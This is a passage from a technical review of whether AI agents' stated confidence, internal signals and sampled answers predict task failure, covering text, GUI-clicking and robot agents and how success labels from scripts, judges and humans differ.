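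The strictest test of timing uses only the agent's confidence at the first step (step 0). All attempts at a task begin with the same observation, so only random sampling, including the choice of first action, can make the agent's confidence differ between them. A high pooled AUROC at step 0 therefore mostly reflects knowledge of the task.

### Training on recorded attempts

Hathidara trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, in three text-only environments: ALFWorld (household tasks), TextWorld (text adventures) and WebShop (online shopping). The first experiment used one recorded attempt per game. The model read the record up to a certain step, chose an action and stated its confidence *c* that the episode would succeed. The confidence part of its reward was

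1 − (*c* − *Y*)²

which is one minus the squared error in the Brier score. The full reward added 0.3 times this amount to 0.5 for repeating the recorded action and 0.2 for using the right format.

| Pooled AUROC on new games | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, untrained | 0.517 | 0.578 | 0.462 |
| Stated confidence, trained | 0.681 | 0.722 | 0.850 |
| Step number and output length only | 0.787 | 0.855 | 0.799 |
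| Untrained confidence, with step number and length removed | 0.534 | 0.479 | 0.509 |
| Trained confidence, with step number and length removed | 0.626 | 0.677 | 0.811 |

Training improved failure prediction in all three environments, but a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the model's output still did better in two of them. The last two rows show the results after subtracting what a straight-line fit predicts from those two quantities. The trained model's confidence is still informative after this subtraction, so the model learned more than just to lower its confidence over time.

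The remaining information could still be about task difficulty. Each game had only one recorded attempt, so it was not possible to compare successful and failed attempts at the same game. The WebShop result is also less certain because the test data contained only 18 to 23 successes.

The exact reward formula made little difference on WebShop. Six formulas, including one based only on the order of the confidences, gave AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.88. These differences are within chance variation, since repeating the same training with another random seed changed the AUROC by 0.03 to 0.08. Without a reward for confidence, the AUROC was 0.56.

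### Training on live attempts

In the second experiment, the text-only agent learned from its own attempts in ALFWorld, making six at each training task in a batch. Hathidara compared four rewards based on the Brier score. Each had an extra term to spread out the confidences or keep them away from 0 and 1, and two gave successes and failures equal weight. A control agent received no reward for accurate confidence.

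The test used 128 new tasks. The agent completed about 20% of its attempts before training and 19% to 20% after training with the four confidence rewards.

| AUROC in live ALFWorld | Untrained | Control | Four confidence rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, all steps | 0.740 | 0.754 | 0.742–0.799 |
| Step number only, all steps | 0.817 | 0.853 | 0.827–0.845 |
| Pooled, first three steps | 0.689 | 0.708 | 0.737–0.790 |
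| Pooled, first step | 0.562 | 0.568 | 0.642–0.700 |
| Between-task, first three steps | 0.825 | 0.858 | 0.848–0.897 |
| Within-task, first three steps | 0.606 | 0.571 | 0.585–0.661 |
| Within-task, first step | 0.529 | 0.507 | 0.450–0.602 |
| Within-task, same step, all steps | 0.633 | 0.646 | 0.607–0.685 |

The clearest gain is in the pooled score at the first step. On 64 tasks where Hathidara turned off random sampling, the untrained agent always stated a confidence of 0.50 at that step. It began to tell easy tasks from hard ones only after it had seen the result of an action, while the trained agent did so from the first step.

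Such an early warning could help a user decide which tasks to delegate. But training barely improved the ranking of whole tasks by the agent's confidence after a few steps. Among the half of tasks with the highest early confidence, the success rate was 36% for the untrained agent and 35% to 36% for the trained ones.

Training produced no clear gain in foresight. Hathidara had chosen within-task AUROC over the first three steps as the main test before seeing the results, and none of the four rewards passed it. On tasks that had both successes and failures before and after training, the score fell by 0.03 to 0.09, but these comparisons used only 7 to 13 tasks and the changes could be due to chance. The untrained agent had some foresight over the whole episode, with a same-step score of 0.633 (95% interval 0.565 to 0.715), and training didn't measurably change this.

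The fall in ECE from 0.42 to below 0.12 is also less impressive because much of it came from average confidence dropping from 0.48 to between 0.08 and 0.16. Only about 5% of steps belonged to successful attempts, because failed attempts last longer. The trained agents' Brier scores were between 0.044 and 0.054, and always forecasting the success rate would have scored about the same. In the first three steps, the agents scored 0.137 to 0.157, slightly better than the constant forecast's 0.151 to 0.162 or so.

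A live test in TextWorld appeared more promising. On tasks that had both successes and failures before and after training, within-task AUROC rose by 0.265 at the first step and by 0.070 over the first three, and both 95% intervals excluded zero. But the average over all mixed-outcome tasks rose only from 0.476 to 0.506 for the first three steps, so the trained agent's confidence still separated successes from failures no better than chance. Hathidara also couldn't rule out that the gain came from the agent stating its confidence in the right format more often.

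### How far the results reach

Too few tasks had both successes and failures for a precise test of foresight. The untrained agent never completed 90 of the 128 ALFWorld tasks and always completed 18, which left 20 for the within-task measures. On WebShop, live success rates were about 1%, which left only two or three tasks.

Each live agent also came from a single training run. Differences between random seeds in the recorded-attempt experiment were nearly as large as the live agents' gains of 0.05 to 0.10 in early pooled AUROC, so another run could give noticeably different results. A larger, 14-billion-parameter model improved from 0.697 to 0.729 over all steps, which could be due to chance.

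Results from small models may also overstate how well failures can be predicted in stronger ones. Across 17 text-only agents, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that failures were harder to predict within a task for more capable agents. The within-task AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest model and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. These predictors used the record of each attempt rather than stated confidence, which might behave differently.

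Foresight may also take more than three steps to appear. In a group of text-only coding attempts that all lasted at least ten turns, the within-task AUROC rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. Hathidara's early window removes the effect of elapsed time but leaves out most of the evidence an agent could use.

### Repeated attempts by multimodal agents

The closest multimodal tests use signals from inside robot controllers instead of stated confidence. In *JEPA Policy*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) present a controller that chooses a robot's movements from camera images and predicts an internal representation of the view 0.2 seconds ahead. A large prediction error suggests something has gone wrong. They tested this signal on 5,200 simulated attempts at eight tasks, using only the first five decisions in each attempt so that elapsed time couldn't affect the result.

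The AUROC ranged from 0.554 to 0.754 within single tasks, and seven of the eight 95% intervals excluded 0.5. It was 0.501 when all eight tasks were pooled. The typical error size differed between tasks, so an error that was normal in one could be a warning in another. This is a real example of the last agent in the opening table, which has information about failures that doesn't show up in a pooled score.

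The link between larger errors and failure isn't yet proof of foresight about individual attempts. Each task's results combine three separately trained controllers, and a weaker controller could have both larger errors and more failures. Different starting positions could also make some attempts at the same task harder than others.

The same doubt applies to other early warnings of robot failure. After the first step, the *SAFE* detector predicted 40% of π<sub>0</sub>-FAST's failures in LIBERO. Elapsed time can't explain these predictions, but the detector may have recognised a hard task or an awkward starting position.

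*CalVLA* tries to remove the effect of task difficulty during training. It pairs a successful and a failed attempt at the same task, about the same fraction of the way through each, and trains OpenVLA to give higher probabilities to its actions in the successful one. Using the same confidence measure before and after training, the average AUROC at steps 130 and 260 across ten LIBERO tasks rose from 0.449 to 0.733, while the success rate fell from 58% to 55%. But the published test pools the ten tasks, so it can't show how much of the gain came from foresight. The robot chooses its actions without random sampling, so repeating an attempt from an identical start in the simulator should give the same outcome.

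*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.70 within single tasks on a physical robot. There were few attempts, so the 95% intervals are wide (0.64 to 1.00 and 0.49 to 0.90), and the lower score could be no better than chance.

On many tasks, computer-use agents succeed in some runs and fail in others. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, ran an agent based on GPT-5 ten times on each OSWorld task. It succeeded at least once on about 78% of tasks and every time on about 36%, so about 42% had both outcomes. In *GUI-HARVEST* (2026), 12% to 20% of 361 OSWorld tasks had both a zero and a positive score across three runs. Asking agents that work from screenshots for their confidence during runs like these would allow a direct test of their foresight.

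Some differences between two runs are unpredictable. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues found that clearer instructions made success more consistent, because when instructions are unclear, an agent may choose a reasonable interpretation that the scoring script doesn't accept. The agent could do exactly what it intended and have no way of knowing that the script would mark the run as a failure.

### A test that could settle the question

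A decisive test would start with a pilot to find tasks that the agent completes in roughly 30% to 70% of attempts. New attempts would then start from the same saved state, so outcomes could differ only if the agent's actions or the simulator's responses vary randomly. If an agent succeeds half the time, ten attempts will almost always include at least one success and one failure.

As in the proposed test of wording, researchers would use copies of the recordings and ask the agent for its confidence at fixed step numbers. They would report all four AUROC measures and compare stated confidence with three simple predictors: the task's success rate in other attempts, the step number, and a model given only the instruction and first image. Desktop runs need an extra precaution because *GUI-HARVEST* found that even the first screenshots differ after a clean reset, for example in the clock or notifications.

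The number of tasks needed depends on how many successes and failures each one has. If task *s* has *P<sub>s</sub>* failures and *N<sub>s</sub>* successes, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues give the standard deviation of the within-task AUROC for random confidence as

√( Σ<sub>*s*</sub> *P<sub>s</sub>N<sub>s</sub>*(*P<sub>s</sub>* + *N<sub>s</sub>* + 1)/12 ) / Σ<sub>*s*</sub> *P<sub>s</sub>N<sub>s</sub>*

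when each attempt has one confidence score and tasks with more success-failure pairs count for more. With five successes and five failures per task, an 80% chance of detecting a true AUROC of 0.60 requires about 29 tasks, or 290 attempts. An AUROC of 0.55 requires about 115 tasks. At the *OSWorld 2.0* rate of $72 per attempt, the two tests would cost about $21,000 and $83,000, plus the pilot. Running each task 20 times would hardly reduce the total number of attempts, so it is better to add tasks than repetitions beyond ten.

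A score above 0.5 could still come from confidence falling after the agent has seen its mistakes. Marking when each failure began, as Ma and colleagues do for robots, would show whether confidence fell before that point or only afterwards.

Some robot experiments already include enough attempts for this test but repeat each task too few times. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) ran more than 800 attempts of 90 seconds each on real robots, but each controller attempted each variant of a task only once. A test with 290 attempts of that length would take just over seven hours to run, plus the time to put every object back in the same place between attempts.

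## Stated confidence compared with internal and sampled signals

An agent's output probabilities, internal activity and answers to repeated questions may all differ between successes and failures, so researchers can use them as evidence of reliability. Some researchers expect these signals to be better evidence than stated confidence, which can reflect habits of speech rather than reliability. However, stated confidence is available from any model that returns text, and researchers can ask for it about a whole task.

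It's also unclear whether a signal chosen on one agent works on another. Researchers can inspect the internals of an open-weight model but not those of a commercial one, so it would be convenient to find the best signal on an open-weight model and use it on a commercial one. Most of the multimodal evidence comes from GUI grounding, where each test is a single click.

### What the other signals measure

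A model writes a click such as (502, 318) as a series of tokens and assigns a probability to each. Averaging those probabilities takes no extra model runs, but most tokens in a response don't affect where the click lands. *How Many Pixels Is a Digit Worth?* reports that the agent MAI-UI-8B had an average token probability of 0.94 on ScreenSpot-Pro, where its accuracy was 49.4%, and 0.95 on the easier ScreenSpot-V2, where its accuracy was 94.5%.

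Agreement among repeated answers requires only the model's output. Suppose an agent clicks on "Save", and five random repeats give three clicks on "Save", one on "Print" and one on "Close". The share that agrees with the original click is 0.6. Another measure is the entropy of the groups,

−Σ *q* ln *q*

where *q* is each group's share. Here it is 0.95, compared with 0 if all five clicks agree and 1.61 if all five differ. Researchers can also reword the instruction or slightly alter the screenshot to see whether the click moves. None of this catches a model that makes the same mistake every time.

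A probe is a small classifier that predicts success from the model's hidden state, the list of numbers that represents its internal activity at one layer. The simplest probe calculates

*p* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*w*·*h* + *b*)</sup>)

where *h* is the hidden state, and training on attempts with known outcomes sets the weights *w* and *b*.

Distance from familiar data also uses the hidden state. If *μ* is the average hidden state of familiar examples and Σ describes how they vary, the Mahalanobis distance is

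*D*(*h*) = (*h* − *μ*)<sup>T</sup> Σ<sup>−1</sup> (*h* − *μ*)

A large distance between a hidden state and a reference group suggests an unfamiliar situation. But hidden states also vary for reasons unrelated to success, so a relative version subtracts the hidden state's distance to a broader background group. In ARGUS, a benchmark by Kumar and colleagues that compares confidence signals, the plain distance had AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.58 across 16 combinations of model and dataset, and the relative version had AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.86.

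| Signal | Access needed | Extra model runs per click |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Token probabilities | None |
| Agreement | Output only | 5 in ARGUS, 10 in some other tests |
| Changed instruction or image | Output only | 3 for each kind of change in ARGUS |
| Hidden-state probe | Hidden states and labelled attempts | None |
| Distance from familiar data | Hidden states and reference examples | None |
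| Attention between tokens | The model's attention weights | None |
| Stated confidence | Output only | None if the model gives it with the click, otherwise usually one |

### Twenty-seven signals in ARGUS

ARGUS includes four open-weight models. Two are general-purpose (the 7-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL), and two specialise in operating screens (UI-TARS-1.5-7B and POINTS-GUI-G-8B). Each model makes one click by always choosing the most likely token, and all 27 signals are used to assess that click.

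Kumar and colleagues train the probes and set any thresholds on a random fifth of the clicks, then test only on the rest. They repeat this with 50 random splits and average the results. Testing on the training clicks could let a probe with thousands of inputs score well by memorising them.

ARGUS measures AUROC, AURC, ECE and the Brier score. It also measures how many errors a user would avoid by rejecting up to half of the clicks, compared with a perfect ranking. The table lists AUROCs for four of the signals on ScreenSpot-Pro.

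| Model | Accuracy | Token probabilities | Agreement of five clicks | Hidden-state probe | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 27.4% | 0.873 | 0.795 | 0.883 | 0.587 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 44.7% | 0.804 | 0.505 | 0.889 | 0.654 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 40.7% | 0.780 | 0.813 | 0.877 | 0.582 |
| POINTS-GUI-G-8B | 58.3% | 0.766 | 0.621 | 0.881 | 0.481 |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.7% | – | 0.702 | – | 0.711 |
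| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 34.1% | – | 0.684 | – | 0.695 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31.3% | – | 0.733 | – | 0.817 |

In the open-weight models, the probe had the highest AUROC each time, and its score hardly varied. Across all four datasets, a probe or a relative distance was the best signal in 13 of the 16 settings. Agreement among a model's five clicks was much less reliable. It worked well for the smaller Qwen model but was no better than chance for the larger one. This would happen if the larger model's clicks nearly always landed close together, whether right or wrong.

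Stated confidence was a weak predictor of failure in the open-weight models. Its AUROC averaged 0.597 for the two general-purpose models and 0.539 for the two specialists. Training on screens may have weakened the specialists' ability to express uncertainty. Yu and colleagues suspected that training on Minecraft had a similar effect.

The probe has an advantage in this comparison, however, because it learned from labelled clicks by the same model on the same dataset. A fifth of ScreenSpot-Pro's 1,581 clicks is about 316. Stated confidence needs no labels to rank clicks. Someone without labelled clicks would have to choose between stated confidence, token probabilities and agreement. On ScreenSpot-Pro, token probabilities beat stated confidence in all four open-weight models.

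Good ranking also didn't guarantee good calibration. Some hidden-state signals still had an ECE above 0.40 after recalibration on OSWorld-G, a set of desktop screenshots. None of these signals had the best AUROC among hidden-state signals in its setting.

### Stated confidence in commercial models

The companies behind the three commercial models don't provide hidden states or token probabilities, so only eight of the 27 signals can be computed for these models. The eight are two versions of stated confidence, four measures of agreement, and two signals based on changing the instruction or image. Kumar and colleagues drop the other 19 instead of substituting approximations under the same names.

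The table gives the AUROC of one-stage stated confidence, with the model's accuracy in brackets. UI-Vision, like OSWorld-G, consists of desktop screenshots.

| Dataset | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot-V2 | 0.556 (87.0%) | 0.524 (45.2%) | 0.966 (44.7%) |
| ScreenSpot-Pro | 0.711 (36.7%) | 0.695 (34.1%) | 0.817 (31.3%) |
| OSWorld-G | 0.703 (66.7%) | 0.478 (36.3%) | 0.880 (31.1%) |
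| UI-Vision | 0.723 (48.5%) | 0.516 (36.9%) | 0.636 (44.4%) |

Some version of stated confidence was the best of the eight signals in six of the 12 settings. In the other six, the best signal was the share of repeated clicks that agreed with the original click.

The commercial models in the table average 0.684, compared with 0.597 for the general-purpose open-weight models. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the commercial models' greater capability or better self-assessment may explain part of this gap. But most of the gap comes from Gemini. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone average 0.613, barely above the open-weight models.

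Gemini's 0.966 on ScreenSpot-V2 comes from 273 clicks in two groups. In one group of 125 clicks, its average confidence was about 94%, and 95% of the clicks were correct. In the other 148, its confidence was close to zero, and 2% were correct. If these numbers are right, Gemini's confidence was nearly perfect for both calibration and failure prediction.

Gemini's AUROC may be misleading. Gemini left out its confidence in about half of its responses, and the paper doesn't explain how this fits with 273 scored clicks out of 300. If the analysis treated a missing number as zero confidence, the AUROC would largely show that incomplete responses tended to contain wrong clicks. Gemini's accuracy is also surprisingly low, given that GPT-5.4 and the four open-weight models reach 87% to 96% on this dataset. Some of its responses mixed two coordinate scales, so formatting problems may have caused some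 of the failures.

All the models also had to click without tools. GPT-5.4 reaches 85.4% on ScreenSpot-Pro when it can repeatedly crop and enlarge the screenshot, compared with 36.7% here. A real agent would probably use such tools, and its stated confidence might behave differently with them.

Kumar and colleagues put the signals on the same scale and averaged them in pairs. The average beat the best single signal in 29 of 100 tests.

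### Does the best signal carry over?

To test this, Kumar and colleagues rank the signals by AUROC in each setting and calculate the rank correlation between settings. The correlation is 1 if the signals rank in the same order in two settings, −1 if the order is reversed, and around 0 if the orders are unrelated.

The average over all 120 pairs of open-weight settings was 0.705. It was 0.79 for pairs that differed only in dataset and 0.69 for pairs that differed only in model. So a developer who keeps the same model can often reuse the same signal for a new set of screens.

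The average between the larger Qwen model and the commercial models, compared on the same dataset, was only 0.08. The two averages use different numbers of signals, so a fairer figure to compare with 0.08 is the average between open-weight models on the same dataset with the same eight signals, which was 0.616.

On OSWorld-G, the better signal differed between the two models. For the larger Qwen model, agreement with the original click had an AUROC of 0.772, compared with 0.538 for two-stage stated confidence. For GPT-5.4, agreement had 0.619 and stated confidence had 0.770. A developer who chose agreement based on the Qwen results would have picked the worse signal for GPT-5.4.

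Commercial models also differ from one another. The average correlation between settings within the commercial group was only 0.127, so a signal chosen using Gemini may not suit GPT-5.4.

The estimate of 0.08 is imprecise. Correlations between two random orders of eight signals have a standard deviation of about 0.38, and several of the eight measure agreement among the same clicks. The 12 comparisons ranged from −0.76 to 0.88. The 95% interval for their average runs from −0.22 to 0.37, so the data are compatible with no transfer or a moderate amount. Kumar and colleagues sensibly advise comparing the signals again on labelled clicks from the new model.

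ARGUS tests only whether the ranking of the signals carries over between benchmarks, not whether a trained probe does. Even if probes work well on both ScreenSpot-Pro and OSWorld-G, a probe trained on the first may not work on the second. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues found that a success predictor trained on one robot was almost useless on another.

### How far a click misses

A click that lands just outside a button may do nothing, while one on the other side of the screen may delete a file. Kumar and colleagues therefore also test whether a signal ranks wrong clicks by how badly they miss. They measure the size of a miss as

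*d* = distance from the target's centre / √(width × height)

where the width and height are those of the target. A miss of 100 pixels therefore counts for more on a small icon than on a large panel. In the open-weight models, the signal that best detected errors was also the best at ranking them by size in only two of 16 settings.

Confidence can also be used to draw a circle around a click, sized so that it should contain the target's centre 90% of the time. The basic method measures how far the calibration clicks are from their targets and uses the 90th percentile of those distances as the radius for every new click. An adaptive version draws smaller circles when a confidence signal indicates less risk.

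The basic circles had radii of 132 to 269 pixels for the open-weight models on ScreenSpot-V2, and 833 to 1,547 pixels on ScreenSpot-Pro. Even the smallest circle on ScreenSpot-Pro has an area equal to a quarter of a 3,840 × 2,160 screen, so it would rarely help a user judge whether a click was safe. The adaptive version made the circles 20% to 35% smaller in the four examples in the paper's main text, although the abstract gives 40% to 60%.

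The circles also missed their coverage target in some tests. One more cautious version contained the target's centre 3 to 5 percentage points more often than intended, at the price of larger circles. For Gemini on ScreenSpot-Pro, the basic circles contained it too rarely:

| Intended coverage | Actual coverage |
|---|---|
| 95% | 92.6% |
| 90% | 88.4% |
| 80% | 79.5% |

The coverage guarantee could have failed because the published formula uses the plain 90th percentile, while a conformal threshold needs a slightly higher position to allow for the new click. With 60 calibration clicks, the plain percentile would give an expected coverage of only 54/61, or 88.5%, even if the screens and the model stayed the same. Kumar and colleagues think the calibration clicks may have differed from the test clicks, but they chose the calibration clicks at random and averaged 50 splits, which should have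 evened out such differences.

### Which digit is uncertain

*How Many Pixels Is a Digit Worth?* proposes a signal that ARGUS doesn't include, place-aware coordinate entropy, which uses only the digits of a click's coordinates. Suppose the correct horizontal coordinate is 502 on a scale from 0 to 999. Writing 602 moves the click by a tenth of the screen's width, probably onto something else. Writing 508 moves it by less than a hundredth, so it may still land on the same button. Uncertainty about the hundreds digit is therefore a much stronger warning than uncertainty about the units digit.

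The method calculates the entropy of the model's probabilities for each digit. It is 0 if the model is certain of the digit and 2.30 if all ten digits are equally likely. It then takes a weighted average,

*U* = (100*H*<sub>hundreds</sub> + 10*H*<sub>tens</sub> + *H*<sub>units</sub>) / 111

so the hundreds digit has about 90% of the weight. The table shows two real clicks by the agent EvoCUA-8B in Stata, a statistics program. The tens values follow from the published averages.

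| Click | Hundreds | Tens | Units | Plain average | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.19 | 1.75 | 2.29 | 1.41 | 0.35 |
| Wrong | 2.06 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.92 | 1.90 |

For the correct click, the model located the target roughly but was uncertain about the exact pixel. The plain average ranks this click as riskier than the wrong one, but the weighted average ranks them correctly. When asked whether its answer was true, the model gave "true" a probability of 0.98 for both clicks.

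The next table compares AUROCs on ScreenSpot-Pro.

| Signal | EvoCUA-8B | MAI-UI-8B | UGround-V1-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence from 1 to 10 | 0.395 | 0.423 | 0.463 |
| Spread of ten sampled clicks | 0.724 | 0.673 | 0.810 |
| Digit entropy, plain average | 0.847 | 0.759 | 0.876 |
| Digit entropy, weighted average | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.900 |

Stated confidence did worse than chance in all three agents. Most of the improvement came from looking only at the coordinates, and the weights added an average of 0.022. The weights helped more on ScreenSpot-V2, where the average gain across eight agents was 0.066. The weighted signal was still weak there for MAI-UI-8B, with an AUROC of 0.596.

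When EvoCUA-8B's click and the target's centre had the same hundreds digits, the tens digit was the best single predictor, with an AUROC of 0.81 compared with 0.75 for the hundreds digit.

The EvoCUA-8B results can't cover all 1,581 clicks. The agent's overall accuracy was 35.2%, so at most 70.4% of any half of its clicks could be correct, but the paper reports 81% for its most confident half. The method requires coordinates written as three separate digits, so the analysis probably left out clicks that didn't meet this requirement. If so, the results apply only to a subset on which the agent was more accurate than it was overall.

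The method also needs token probabilities, so it can't replace stated confidence in the three commercial models in ARGUS. It produces a ranking, not a probability, so a user who wants the chance of a correct click has to recalibrate it first.

A further experiment used the signal to choose between six agents. Each agent proposed a click for each of 512 instructions, and the researchers accepted the click with the lowest weighted entropy. This gave an accuracy of 71.7%, compared with 71.1% for always using the best agent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Using the plain average instead gave 69.3%. A signal that ranks each agent's own clicks well may therefore be of little help in choosing between agents.

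### Training a model to state confidence in a click

Weak stated confidence may be a result of how developers train GUI agents, since most training rewards only the click. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *HyperClick*, trained two Qwen2.5-VL models on about 30,000 examples to give a confidence with each click. The reward has one part for a correct click, one for the right format, and one for confidence:

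1 − (*c* − *g*)²

This resembles the reward based on the Brier score in earlier experiments, but *g* is not the 1 or 0 of an outcome label. It is 0 for a click outside the target, and inside the target it depends on how close the click is to the centre:

*g* = exp( −½ [ ((*x* − *x*<sub>0</sub>)/(*W*/4))² + ((*y* − *y*<sub>0</sub>)/(*H*/4))² ] )

Here (*x*<sub>0</sub>, *y*<sub>0</sub>) is the centre, and *W* and *H* are the target's width and height. A click at the centre has *g* = 1. A click just inside the middle of an edge has a *g* of about e<sup>−2</sup>, or 0.14, although a real button would respond to both clicks the same way.

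The best confidence to state under this reward is the chance of hitting the target multiplied by the average *g* of the hits. If clicks landed evenly across the target, that average would be 0.36, so a model certain to hit the target should state 36%. The reward therefore teaches the model to judge how central its click is as well as whether it will hit, so its confidence shouldn't be read as a probability of success.

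The table shows results on ScreenSpot-Pro. The last three columns give the precision of clicks at or above each level of stated confidence.

| Model | Accuracy | 50% | 75% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 37.2% | 37.6% | 37.5% | 40.4% |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 38.3% | 29.5% | 28.9% | 30.0% |
| HyperClick-3B | 41.3% | 70.6% | 76.0% | 78.0% |
| HyperClick-7B | 48.2% | 61.3% | 64.6% | 78.7% |

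High stated confidence in UI-TARS is almost no indication that a click is correct, and MiMo-VL's high-confidence clicks are correct less often than its clicks overall. After HyperClick's training, high-confidence clicks are much more likely to be correct, so unreliable stated confidence is not a fixed property of small models.

The trained models are still overconfident at the top of the scale. When the larger model's stated confidence is at least 95%, it is right 78.7% of the time, a gap of at least 16 points. The comparison also omits how many clicks reach each confidence level, which a user would need to know before setting a threshold.

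It is also unclear whether rewarding central clicks was better than using ordinary outcome labels. Zhang and colleagues report 48.2% accuracy with central-click rewards and 47.7% with outcome labels. With 1,581 clicks, a difference of half a point could easily be due to chance, and the comparison covers only accuracy, not the quality of the stated confidence.

### From a click to an episode

In GUI grounding, the model receives an instruction that names the right target, while an agent filing an expense claim has to decide for itself what to click. A signal that detects misplaced clicks wouldn't help if the agent submitted the form with two receipts missing, because the click on the submit button would be correctly placed.

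*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) tests hidden-state signals on whole episodes, though only for coding agents that work purely in text. Three open-weight models worked on 1,014 database queries, 971 Python exercises and 200 tasks in a Linux command shell, with at most ten turns per task. Automatic checks determined whether each episode succeeded.

Mammen and colleagues' main method takes the hidden state at the end of each action, just before the environment responds, and averages it over the episode. It compresses the average to 64 numbers and trains a probe on them. A second method describes how the hidden state moves from one stage to the next, including how far and how directly. They compare both methods with the average token probability and with Holistic Trajectory Calibration, which uses token probabilities from the whole episode. They always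 test on tasks that were not used for training.

| Signal | Average AUROC over nine settings | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.55 | 0.45–0.70 |
| Holistic Trajectory Calibration | 0.70 | 0.58–0.80 |
| Movement of the hidden state | 0.70 | 0.62–0.79 |
| Probe on actions | 0.76 | 0.65–0.84 |

The probe on actions did best in eight of the nine combinations of model and task type. Describing how the hidden state moved was no better on average than using token probabilities over the episode, so access to internal activity isn't enough by itself.

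Like a constant forecaster, the recalibrated token probabilities for the DeepSeek model in the command shell were well calibrated but did not separate successes from failures. They had an ECE of 0.006 and an AUROC of 0.482. Their Brier score was 0.175, almost the same as always forecasting the 22.5% success rate. A user who looked only at ECE would have chosen this signal over the probe, which had an ECE of 0.042 and an AUROC of 0.650.

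The probe may succeed partly by recognising hard tasks. Each model attempted each task once, so the results can't separate predicting that a task is hard from predicting that a particular attempt will fail. Mammen and colleagues say the probe could run while an agent is working, but their main scores use the average over all actions in a finished episode. By then the hidden states may also reflect how long the agent has been trying.

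The experiment doesn't test stated confidence or transfer between models, so it doesn't settle either of this section's disagreements for whole episodes. The click studies don't either, because none of them follows an agent through a complete desktop, phone or web task.

Labels are also much more expensive for episodes than for clicks. About 300 labelled clicks were enough to train ARGUS's probes on ScreenSpot-Pro. The 1,014 database episodes would cost about $73,000 at the *OSWorld 2.0* rate of $72 each, although an open-weight agent would probably be cheaper to run. An agent can state its confidence in a long task without any labelled episodes, but some are still needed to check whether that confidence is reliable.

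## How success is judged and what labelling errors do

The scoring script gave the expense claim 0.76 out of 1, which counts as a failure under the strict rule. A finance department might have paid the claim anyway and asked for the missing images later. If the agent had stated 90% confidence, its squared error would have been 0.81 with the claim labelled a failure, as the script labelled it, and 0.01 with the claim labelled a success.

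When a task has many acceptable endings, two evaluations of the same agent can reach opposite conclusions because they define success differently or because one of them applies its definition incorrectly.

### What counts as success

Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, judge success by whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. They assume this user would forgive an agent for rounding $5.95 to $6, but not for buying a warranty nobody asked for. People may still disagree about some cases, such as whether an agent asked where NeurIPS 2025 is taking place can leave out the second venue in Mexico City.

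Evaluators also have to decide how to score partial success. Rosset and colleagues give each episode a pass or fail for the outcome and a separate execution score, which is the points earned divided by the points available. An agent that does everything right until it meets a login wall gets full marks for execution but fails the task. Human annotators in *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) record more detail by marking which subgoals each step works towards and whether it completes them, but someone still has to decide which subgoals a successful episode needs.

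*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter rule to answers. It counts an episode as a failure if the agent gives a correct answer from memory without checking it on the computer. An agent that states 95% confidence in such an answer may be right about the answer but will look overconfident. The agent's confidence and the label refer to different events, so this isn't a labelling error. Researchers can avoid the mismatch by telling the agent the success rule when they ask for its confidence.

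### Four sources of labels

| Source of the label | What it examines | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator's internal state | Exact facts about the simulated world | Side effects and partial success that nobody defined in advance |
| Script | Chosen files, pages or records at the end | Valid alternatives, side effects elsewhere |
| Human judgement | Screenshots and actions, sometimes the computer itself | State that never appears on screen |
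| Vision-language model | Some or all screenshots, often with the agent's text | Hidden state, earlier events, false claims by the agent |

Checking internal state, as the Minecraft experiments did to check perception, is the most exact of the four ways to judge success. But a check for a diamond in the inventory passes even if the agent destroyed the player's house to get it, and a live email account has no such record of its state.

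Scripts can judge success outside simulators but often reject valid results. In *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), six experts reviewed 1,302 episodes by four web agents. In one task, the reference answer was "Acadia National Park", and the script rejected a full sentence containing it. Overall, the scripts accepted only 55.9% of the episodes that the experts considered successful, and the experts considered 16% of the accepted episodes failures.

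The table shows how much the source of the labels affects success rates on WebArena, a set of tasks on copies of real websites. The automatic judge is GPT-4o.

| Agent | Experts | Automatic judge | Script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 (text-only) | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

If Claude's average confidence had been 55%, it would have matched the success rate based on the experts' labels. It would have appeared overconfident by 24 points using the script's labels and underconfident by 9 points using the automatic judge's.

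*Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) also found that scripts for judging desktop tasks rejected some successful episodes. Its human check of episodes from OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of OSWorld, found no failures among those the scripts had accepted. Among the rejected episodes, one annotator identified 37 successes and another identified 35, and they agreed on 34. In one case, the agent had used shell commands for a task whose script was written for the graphical interface. If there was one episode for each of the roughly 360 tasks, the scripts understated the success rate by about nine percentage points.

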